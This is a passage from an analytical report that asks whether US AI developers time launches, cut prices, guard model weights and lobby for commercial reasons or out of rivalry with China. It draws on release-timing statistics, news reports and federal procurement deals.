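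| Matches expected among 20 launches | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Actual matches | 8 | 3 |
| Chance of at least that many by luck | 3% | 53% |

This company appears to respond to American rivals, but its three matches with Chinese rivals are about the number expected by chance. Comparing the eight American matches directly with the three Chinese ones would have exaggerated the difference, because even a company that ignored all its rivals would match more American launches than Chinese ones.

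### What studies of release timing have found

Nobody seems to have published a version of this test that separates American from Chinese rivals. The closest study is *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which examines how quickly AI models lose their commercial value. It uses weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies.

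Between February 2024 and May 2026, 30 models that ranked in the top tenth for capability on arrival entered this marketplace. Eight were Anthropic's, and they arrived a median of one week after a rival's model. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the market leader responding to its competitors.

They don't report what chance would produce, but a rough calculation is possible. The other companies released 22 such models in 116 weeks. If those launches had come at random times, the median time from a rival's latest launch to a randomly chosen date would be about 3.7 weeks. Anthropic's one week is much shorter, so Anthropic probably responds to rivals, or to something that affects all the companies. But eight launches is a small sample, and with weekly data "one week" can mean anything up to 13 days. A random date would come that soon after a rival's launch about three times in ten, and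 at least five of eight random dates would do so about 7% of the time.

Launches also seem to bunch together. An average of 0.54 models in the top quarter for capability came out each week. If they had arrived at random at that rate, about 42% of weeks would have had at least one, but only 24% did. Some of the bunching must come from companies that release a large model and a small one on the same day, which isn't a response to a competitor.

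Comparing the weeks before and after a launch doesn't work well when launches are so frequent. An older model lost about 23% of its share of revenue in the four weeks after a comparable rival's launch, and about 21% in the rare four-week periods with no such launch nearby. Zhang and colleagues concluded that launches overlap too much for an event study to separate their effects on sales, and a study of release dates would have the same problem.

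Zhang and colleagues' results show why a company would care about release dates for purely commercial reasons. A leading model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, mostly to newer models from other companies, so delaying the release of a finished model reduces its value. Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that cared only about profit. Depending on the cost of a release, each launched one to two months or five to six months after the other, and never in the same month. The simulation didn't include countries, so companies can respond regularly to each other's launches without any geopolitical motive.

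Consumer apps may create less pressure to respond to a rival's release. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues looked at 15 launches and found that the total number of daily users across seven AI apps grew by an average of 13.7% in the 30 days after each one. Rivals gained users too, as Claude did when OpenAI released o3. The 30-day periods overlap, as they acknowledge, and the whole market was growing quickly, so the launches may not explain all of this growth. But on OpenRouter a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text, so companies probably have the most reason to respond quickly to rivals' releases in coding and other business tools.

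### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Google had published the date well in advance, so OpenAI could plan around it.

The launch's timing, on the eve of Google's conference, is good evidence that OpenAI chose the day with Google in mind, because a launch would rarely fall on that day by chance. The coincidence is a little less remarkable than it looks, since people would have been just as struck by a launch during the conference or on the eve of a Microsoft or Apple event. The timing also doesn't show how far OpenAI moved the launch, since it might have been ready a week earlier or might have needed another week.

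The choice of day is also much easier to explain commercially. A launch the day before Google's conference competes for the attention of journalists and software developers, but a one-day difference between two American companies would not help either of them stay ahead of China.

### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, as technology shares plunged, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that having a new competitor was invigorating, and that "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* has the full post). The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* interpreted this to mean that some upcoming products would arrive sooner.

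OpenAI may already have planned the promised releases, although this looks like the clearest case of an American company changing its schedule because of a Chinese one. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* noted at the time that the releases might involve o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. In December, Altman had said that the smaller version, o3-mini, would come out around the end of January, with the full model shortly afterwards. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, roughly as planned, but didn't release the full o3 until April.

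OpenAI clearly took DeepSeek seriously and may have brought some products forward. Altman later said the company had declared a "code red", its term for an all-out effort against a competitor (Fortune, 2025). But although OpenAI promised to speed up, there is no sign that it moved up the date of that month's best-known launch. The promise was also obviously useful commercially, since investors were wondering that day whether DeepSeek had made American models look overpriced.

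Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most Chinese offices are closed. It compared the model directly with DeepSeek's V3. A company would be unlikely to choose that date freely, so Alibaba was probably responding to something urgent, most likely DeepSeek, which is also based in Hangzhou. Alibaba may also have wanted to benefit from the sudden worldwide interest in Chinese AI. The two explanations are compatible, and both are commercial.

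An event study with a four-day window could easily misclassify OpenAI's o3-mini as a response to Alibaba, because it came out two days after Qwen2.5-Max. OpenAI had announced the approximate release date more than a month before Alibaba's launch.

### The code red after Gemini 3

The strongest evidence that a company moved a launch because of a rival is OpenAI's response to Google in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 in November to excellent reviews. On December 1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delaying work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) pointed out that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

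That Friday The Verge reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, that the company had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th (recounted in Sun, 2025). OpenAI released the model on the 11th. If those people were right, the launch came forward by between a few days and three weeks.

OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, who runs its consumer products, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, added that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

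Most of this is consistent with The Verge's report. A company can spend months on a model, finish it in November and still decide in December to release it two weeks sooner. Only Simo's remark about the week directly contradicts the report, and she also said the extra resources from the code red had helped the release. According to The Information, an OpenAI executive had told colleagues earlier that month that the company wanted to release a version of the model, then called Garlic, as soon as possible. So OpenAI probably brought the launch forward, though the evidence for the original date comes from anonymous sources.

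The reasons for the memo were commercial. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford reported in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (2025) that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in November, the second monthly drop of the year, while Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. A former OpenAI researcher told them that if Google pulled ahead in performance, it would kill OpenAI's business of selling model access to other companies. OpenAI postponed several projects meant to bring in revenue, which suggests that the alarm was genuine.

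Altman also told teams to pause work toward AGI and on a video app so they could concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. That would be an odd decision for a company whose greatest fear was that China would reach AGI first. But the code red was to last only eight weeks, and ChatGPT's revenue helps pay for AGI research, so a company worried about both Google and China might have done the same.

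Kahn and colleagues also found that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Claude, so it has used the same emergency procedure against one Chinese rival and two American ones. That December, according to Fortune, Altman explained the code reds over Google and DeepSeek by saying it is good to act quickly when a competitor may be a threat. A comparison in which only the rival's nationality changed would separate the two motives. This one comes close, and the similar reactions favor the commercial explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the DeepSeek code red was equally intense.

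### The launches of February and April 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). OODA Loop described OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. Independent schedules would almost never produce such a small gap, so at least one company must have known or accurately guessed the other's plans.

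But both models were finished, so launching them minutes apart may have required one company to move its announcement by only a few hours. Both companies also had Super Bowl advertisements running that Sunday, which gave them the same reason to launch that week. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) observed that both were going after a wider range of professional work. This suggests that they were competing for the same customers, but only an internal schedule would show whether the competition brought either model out weeks sooner.

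The April launches are much less informative. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, a week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). DeepSeek released V4 the same month. Someone could therefore cite the timing of GPT-5.5 as evidence that OpenAI watches either Anthropic or China. But if five rivals each release a model every eight weeks, about half of all launches would come within a week of a rival's by chance, so the timing is weak evidence for either view without a record that a company changed its release date.

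### Shortened safety testing

Evidence that a company cut its safety testing short is often more useful than the launch date, because it shows that the company put the date ahead of work it would otherwise have done. But it shows which rival the company was responding to only if someone explains why the date couldn't move.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet it. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. The Post's account makes the coincidence with Google's conference more significant, because OpenAI could have given the team another week if the date had been flexible.

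The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check o3, while one person said testers were given six months for GPT-4. The newspaper attributed the hurry to competitive pressure and named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that could explain some of the difference. The newspaper's list included no Chinese company, but that doesn't rule out pressure from China, because OpenAI released o3 less than three months after DeepSeek released R1.

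There is less evidence about GPT-5.2. Garner's *When Speed Beats Perfection* (2025) repeats a report that superiors overruled some employees who wanted more time before the launch. The employees may have been worried about quality rather than safety. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) noted heavy criticism that OpenAI was rushing models to market despite safety risks, but Simo denied that GPT-5.2 was rushed and said it was safer than its predecessors.

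In all three cases, reporters named only American rivals. That fits the commercial explanation, although reporters who cover Silicon Valley may think of American rivals first. All three cases also involve OpenAI, so they aren't good evidence about how Anthropic or Google sets release dates.

### Government control of release dates since June 2026

Release dates became a weaker indicator in June 2026, when the US government began to influence them directly. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. That month an executive order also set up an officially voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis on Lawfare, a national security law site, called the result a licensing system in practice.

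OpenAI also changed its next launch, GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that the model would go to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked for this, according to The Information. He said this was the best way to release it widely as soon as possible. Anthropic had done something similar in April with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so a limited first release doesn't necessarily mean the government ordered it.

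A release date reveals less about a company if the government influenced it. In an invented example, a company that responds to its rivals launches within four days of a rival 60% of the time, and a company that ignores them does so 30% of the time, so a close launch is twice as likely from the first company. If Washington sets half of all dates without regard to rivals' launches, the first company's figure falls to 45%, and a close launch is only 1.5 times as likely. If officials clear several models in the same week, even companies that ignore one another will seem to be responding to each other.

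Government delays can also make an American release look like a response to a Chinese one. Suppose an American company finishes a model on the 1st of the month, a Chinese company releases one on the 10th, and Washington allows the American release on the 12th. The American model comes out two days after the Chinese one, even though the American company was ready first. The date on which a company hands its model to the government would be better evidence of the company's own timing, but that date isn't normally public.

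Researchers can sometimes measure how much regulation delays a model by comparing its release dates across countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compared release dates in those markets with American ones and found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late. The method works only if the model came out on time somewhere, so it can't measure a delay that the US government imposes everywhere at once.

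The launches of autumn 2026 combine these problems. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Fable 5.2 came out 17 days after Kimi's first release but five days after its weights were published, so an observer using a seven-day window would count it as a response to China only if they measured from the publication of the weights.

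Rivals could also anticipate some of these launches. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how people on X find clues about unreleased models. They noticed signs that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 on some accounts before its release, and some used numerology to guess when OpenAI's Astra would appear. The rumors are often wrong, but a company that believes one can respond before its rival launches. An event study limited to the days after a launch would miss that response, or even count the rival's launch as the response.

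## How companies act with and without a Chinese rival

Release dates are hard to interpret partly because American and Chinese companies launch models in the same weeks. Commercial and geopolitical motives are easier to separate where American companies compete without a close Chinese rival. They raced one another in 2022 and 2023, when no Chinese developer was close behind, and have since competed to sell to federal agencies that were very unlikely to buy from China. An observer can compare how they acted in these cases with how they act where Chinese models are winning customers.

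### Absent in time or absent from a market

American companies may lack a Chinese rival because no Chinese developer has a model near the frontier yet, or because buyers in a particular market refuse Chinese products. In the first case, the companies face little Chinese competition and little immediate danger from Chinese models. In the second, they face no Chinese competition for those buyers, but the buyers' refusal doesn't make the Chinese army or its hackers any less capable.

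Comparing a company's behavior across markets is a poor way to detect a geopolitical motive. Suppose a company cuts its prices by 60% where it faces Chinese competitors and by 40% where it faces only American ones (both figures are invented). A company that fears Chinese power has that fear in both markets, so subtracting one figure from the other mostly cancels out the fear's effect. The remaining 20 points reflect the effect of having another competitor, which happens to be Chinese.

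| Case | American competitors | Chinese competitors | Danger from Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2022–23 | Yes | No | Distant |
| US government contracts, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low-cost models, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarding a model that no longer earns money | No | No | Yes |

### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within about three weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz of the New York Times compared to pulling a fire alarm. They described a fear that chatbots could upend Google's search business. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) noted that Google's executives were still publicly cautious about adding AI features while the company greatly expanded its efforts to catch up. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to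 help with its AI strategy, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

Microsoft openly sought to win customers from Google. On February 7, 2023, it unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Chief executive Satya Nadella had overseen engineering when Microsoft first built Bing, and Bass (2023) reported that he saw another chance to challenge Google's dominance. Nadella said he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023).

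Both companies rushed. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. A Bard advertisement included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error became widely known. Bing's chatbot insulted some users and told a journalist that it loved him, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Microsoft had good reason to be careful, because in 2016 it had to take down a chatbot called Tay within a day for posting offensive messages (Fortune, 2023).

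No Chinese company had a comparable product that winter. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot on March 16, using recorded demonstrations, three months after Google declared its code red. Google's next scare came from a customer, Samsung, which was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. That put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk (Fortune (2023)).

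The best evidence in this episode is the sudden change in Google's behavior. Google already had a chatbot called LaMDA but had kept it from general release. Little about the Chinese threat changed between November and December 2022, so it can't by itself explain why a cautious company suddenly hurried, but ChatGPT's release can. Any fear of China that Google's leaders felt in 2022 wasn't enough to make them release a chatbot, though a stronger fear might be enough today.

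Executives later made the contest sound less urgent. Nadella attributed his talk of taking on Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). That September, OnMSFT's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s response to Satya Nadella’s ‘we made Google dance’* (2023) described Google as in no rush to catch up. What the companies did in February is better evidence than these later statements, because by then neither risked anything by sounding relaxed.

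The episode is better evidence of why companies launch products than of why they train models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which powered Bing's chatbot, in August 2022, so the rush that followed ChatGPT can't explain why OpenAI built the model. A company could launch chatbots quickly because of Google and train its largest models for some other reason, although OpenAI's founders were worrying about Google in emails as early as 2015.

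### One-dollar offers to the US government

In August 2025 three leading American developers offered their products to federal agencies for almost nothing, through deals with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government. On August 6 OpenAI offered a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. The government's previous contract price had been $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. On August 12 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. On August 21 Google offered its products for 47 cents, which TechRepublic's *Google Offers AI Suite to US Government for Less Than 50 Cents* (2025) described as undercutting its rivals. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated in November 2026, also lists Elon Musk's xAI at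 42 cents and the search company Perplexity at 25 cents.

These companies had no realistic Chinese competitor for the contracts, although the law didn't yet exclude one from all of them. In December 2025 Congress passed the defense act for 2026, which bans Chinese AI from the Pentagon's systems. The ban also covers the Pentagon's contractors (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)). Another section of the act requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)). In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a clause that would prohibit foreign AI in work on its contracts, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Industry objected, and in June GSA was still consulting on a revised clause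 (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)).

In November two House committee chairmen were still urging the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A Chinese model could therefore still reach some agencies inside an American product. But OpenAI and Google had no reason to worry in 2025 that the Treasury would replace ChatGPT or Gemini with Kimi.

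A price of $1 makes commercial sense if enough agencies stay and pay later. Let k be the cost of serving an agency during the cheap year, r the chance that it becomes a paying customer, m the yearly profit from it after that, and T the number of years it stays. The offer is worth making when

r × m × T > k

Suppose an agency costs $2 million to serve for the first year, has a 60% chance of staying, and then brings in $2 million of profit a year for two and a quarter years. The expected profit is $2.7 million, so the company comes out ahead. (These figures are invented.)

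Agencies have reasons to stay with their current AI suppliers. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, said in a webinar that most people keep the tool they have because switching is such a pain. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the discounted AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At $1 each, 120 orders would bring in $120. Federal purchasing rules warn officials about suppliers that price below cost to win contracts, and Tillipman argued that the government would have less bargaining power once its staff depended on the tools.

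Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the nominal price with charges for use. OpenAI's new deal takes 50% off its usual rates for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum order (GSA (2026)). Anthropic's discount is 40% and runs until January 2029. Google is keeping its 47-cent price until February 2027. Introductory offers usually work like this, though a company motivated by patriotism would also have to cover its costs eventually. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the low prices also seemed meant partly to push officials to approve the tools sooner.

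Government goodwill is also valuable, because a supplier can suddenly lose federal business. In February 2026, GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA restored Anthropic in March only because a court had paused the order (GSA (2026)).

The companies' sales pitches differed. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) doesn't mention China. It promises less paperwork and cites a pilot in Pennsylvania where state employees saved about 95 minutes a day. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, talked about tools and secure infrastructure (GSA (2025)). Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to a geopolitical argument. He said that "America's AI leadership" required capable tools in government and that the offer would help maintain "our competitive advantage" (GSA (2025)). But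 all three were addressing an administration whose AI plan had the tagline "Winning the Race", so even Amodei's words are weak evidence of his motive.

A company that cared only about American power might also give the government cheap AI, because equipping the government better is one of the most direct ways for AI to strengthen the country. OpenAI's original offer is therefore consistent with either motive. The later offers are easier to explain commercially. Once every agency could have ChatGPT for a dollar, a cheaper Google product added less to American power than OpenAI's offer had, but it could still win Google a customer. The later offers had some public value, since GSA said that a choice of suppliers makes government purchasing more resilient. But Google's price was only 53 cents lower per agency, and that discount was useful mainly as publicity.

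### Competing with cheap Chinese models

The market for low-cost models is open to everyone, and Chinese developers have done well in it. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words. The table shows what developers charged for output in July, from *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), and the December price of Amazon's Ergo, from *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026).

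| Model | Developer | Price of a million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anthropic | $50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 |
| Ergo | Amazon | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 |

Comparing output prices can exaggerate the difference in cost. A coding tool reads the same files many times, and AI companies charge much less for text the model has recently processed. Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 was about 70% cheaper than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 for output but only about 50% cheaper for ordinary input, according to aiproem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*.

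The savings were still large enough to attract well-known American companies. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Airbnb's chief executive said his company was using Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a remark that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in a letter to him about the risks. Lindy, a startup, reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's (Fortune (2026)). In one week in July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used through the marketplace OpenRouter. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that these buyers are thinking about price and are not trying to make a political statement.

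Many American companies that use Chinese models don't pay the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb downloads Qwen, adapts it and runs it on servers in the United States, where it helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. American developers may lose sales even though no money goes to China. The political worry is about dependence and security. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one of its Chinese models but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

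American developers responded partly by releasing open-weight models of their own. OpenAI published two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Altman promoted them as an open AI system created in the United States and based on democratic values. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release them. Businesses that wanted to run a model on their own machines couldn't do that with OpenAI's main products, and an open model could keep them from settling on a competitor's. Altman's patriotic language doesn't show which reason came first.

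Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, with a launch text mostly about speed, cost and control. Amazon (2026) says customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware or adapt to their own data. The text also claims first place among American open-weight models on seven coding tests. Limiting the ranking to American models also helps Amazon, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on some of those tests. On one test that Amazon built, Ergo finished tasks about 50% faster than Kimi and cost about 10% less.

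News coverage was divided the same way. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presented the launch as a challenge to the large AI companies. *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) connected it to the technology race with China. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) described it as a new option for businesses, with drawbacks in performance and licensing.

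Amazon's business explains most of this. It rents out computers and serves Ergo on chips it designed, so a popular free model can bring in money even if Amazon never charges for the weights. Amazon had also added models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in 2025. A company whose main aim was to keep Chinese AI out of American businesses would probably not have done that.

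Ergo's timing also makes it a poor example of a quick response to China. Amazon said it had built the training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months, so it must have started by about January 2026, half a year before Moonshot released Kimi K3. DeepSeek's success in 2025 could still have influenced Amazon's decision.

If companies were mainly trying to keep the world using American technology, they might have offered a cheap and capable open model sooner, even at a loss. More than a year after gpt-oss, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee concluded that the United States still had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. This is only slight evidence against the geopolitical explanation, because a company that fears China also has a good reason not to publish its best weights, which the Chinese army could download too.

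### The price war inside China

The Chinese market reverses the situation in the federal market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese developers compete for most domestic customers without their strongest American rivals. If AI companies undercut one another only when they face a foreign rival, prices in China should have been fairly stable.

Chinese AI companies' prices fell sharply in May 2024. DeepSeek released its V2 model that month at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, then priced one of its Doubao models at 0.8 yuan and advertised it as 99% cheaper than the industry norm. On May 21, Alibaba cut the input price of one of its Qwen models by 97%, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens. Hours later, Baidu made two of its smaller models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said afterwards that he hadn't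 meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek had set its price slightly above cost.

That month, each company was matching another Chinese company's price within days or hours, which is good evidence that they were reacting to one another, even though some American models were also available. Chinese companies could download Meta's Llama, and some used OpenAI's models through intermediaries.

Chinese developers still compete intensely with one another. Z.ai's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July 2026, then fell 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Gordon. Investors evidently thought that one Chinese developer's success was bad for another. Xiaomi, which makes phones, and Meituan, which delivers food, have also released large models. The crowded home market gives Chinese companies a commercial reason to sell abroad, where MiniMax, another developer, earned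 70% of its $79 million revenue in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

Low prices abroad are harder to interpret. Gordon reports that Chinese developers accept thin margins to win market share and make their models a standard, as any ambitious company might. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, adds that wider use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. But the House committees found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing were helping leading developers survive heavy losses. They also quoted a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". So the government may have a geopolitical reason to support low prices even if the companies only want customers. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, is unsure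 whether the companies' various ways of making money from open models will last.

Z.ai has used geopolitics to sell its models. It announced GLM-5.2 days after the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, with the message that no small group should control frontier AI. The announcement sounded political, but it also served Z.ai's business, because the company was courting governments that want models they can run themselves.

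### Whether China adds to the pressure

The chatbot race of 2022–23 best fits two of the four combinations of motive set out earlier: a company has only a commercial motive, or it has both motives and either alone would be enough to make it hurry. The race fits badly with the idea that companies hurry only because of China. But we can't tell from it whether American companies would hurry less today if the Chinese threat disappeared.

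One objection is that the companies may already have expected Chinese competitors. Eric Schmidt's commission and Altman had warned about Chinese AI well before ChatGPT, and people with such views might have wanted to build a lead while they could. That could help explain years of investment in AI, but it doesn't explain well why Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. Supporting the objection would require documents from before 2023 in which executives planned for Chinese competition, or early actions that made sense only if they expected it.

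Comparing American companies before and after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025 would not isolate China's added effect, because too much else has changed. The companies spend far more now than they did in 2023, but they also have many more customers and investors, much better chips, and more evidence that larger models will sell. Any of these could have sped them up without China. The federal contracts don't isolate the effect either, since the Chinese threat was present throughout.

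A more useful comparison would be between two divisions of one company that depend on the same chips and investors but differ in their exposure to Chinese power. If a team building defenses against hackers sped up after a Chinese advance in hacking, while a team making a consumer video app didn't, that would be some evidence of a geopolitical motive. But businesses also buy more protection when hackers improve, so the company would have to show that the defense team wasn't just responding to customer demand.

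### Guarding models from theft

Guarding model weights from foreign spies seems like a good candidate for the reverse of the federal market, an effort against China that protects no revenue. A government that stole a model could use it secretly for hacking, and the company that built it might never lose a customer.

Most security spending does protect revenue, though. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) argues that theft threatens the return on the roughly $700 billion that American companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. The House chairmen, citing federal investigations, said Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of their abilities, a practice called distillation. A company that blocks those accounts is protecting itself from cheaper copies, so we can infer little about its motive from its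 efforts to stop distillation, even when every culprit is Chinese.

Evidence of a geopolitical motive would have to come from protection beyond what the business needs. Suppose a security measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, the measure is worth only $50 million to it, and a purely commercial company won't buy it. A company that also puts a value of $2 billion on the harm to the United States would, because the measure is then worth $150 million. (All these figures are invented.)

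How a company guards its retired models would be a clearer test of its motives. Models lose customers quickly to newer ones, but a model that customers have abandoned may still be good at finding weaknesses in software. A company that guards its retired models as closely as its new ones is protecting something besides current sales. Its motive could still be commercial, because old weights might reveal methods the company still uses, and news of a theft could frighten its customers.

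Some people in Washington think theft is central to China's strategy. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House's China committee for the America First Policy Institute, argued that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to catch up by legitimate means alone. The 2026 defense act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. A company that exceeds that guidance at its own expense would provide better evidence of its motives than one that only follows it, particularly if following it becomes a condition of federal contracts. But companies keep the details of their defenses secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they spend or how they protect models they have stopped selling.

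## Lobbying before and after AI became a security issue

Companies reveal little about how they guard their models, but they make many of their requests to governments in writing. Some of these requests date from before the companies said much about China, so an observer can compare what a company wanted then with what it wants now.

A policy ask is a specific request a company makes of government, such as for a subsidy, an exemption or a rule. Security framing means presenting an AI policy question as a matter of national security, usually against China. If a company makes the same ask before and after it adopts security framing, and only its reason changes, it is probably using the framing to get something it already wanted. If the ask changes, it matters whether the change would save or cost the company money.

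| After the company adopts security framing | Example | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The ask stays the same | A company used to oppose a licensing rule because it would hurt startups, and now opposes it because it would help China | The company would want this even without China |
| The ask changes and would save the company money | A company that once proposed licensing now opposes it | Either motive could explain the change |
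| The ask changes and would cost the company money | A chipmaker requests tighter limits on its own exports | A geopolitical motive becomes more likely |

An unchanged ask is fairly weak evidence, because a rule that saves a company money may also help its country. Suppose that 90% of mainly commercial companies would keep an old ask after they started talking about China, and that 60% of mainly geopolitical ones would too. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5 in favor of a commercial motive. A costly new ask is much rarer and more informative. If 5% of commercial companies would make one and 25% of geopolitical companies would, finding one favors the geopolitical explanation by 5 to 1. (These figures are invented.)

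Lobbyists who cite China to get what they want may also believe what they say. A lobbyist who is afraid of China and also wants lower costs will lead with whichever argument works, and in Washington that is often China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer it was an open secret there that people could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

Lobbying is also only indirect evidence of why companies are racing. It can show why a company wants a copyright exemption, but the company may have other reasons for hurrying to train its next model.

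### Other reasons an argument can change

A company might start talking about China because it has learned something new. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, gave even sincere companies reason to change their arguments. To judge whether a company is sincere, one can check whether it made its argument about China before the news and whether it drops that argument when the facts contradict it.

The audience may also have changed. Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. His administration then asked the public for ideas for doing so. Anyone who replied had a reason to mention China, whatever they had told the previous administration.

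Lobbyists also copy one another. Companies share trade associations and law firms, and a phrase that works for one soon turns up in another's letters. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and a Meta-funded group both complained of a "patchwork" of state laws. Such shared arguments therefore aren't independent evidence of the companies' motives.

Comparing what a company tells two governments at about the same time avoids some of these problems, because the facts about China are the same for both.

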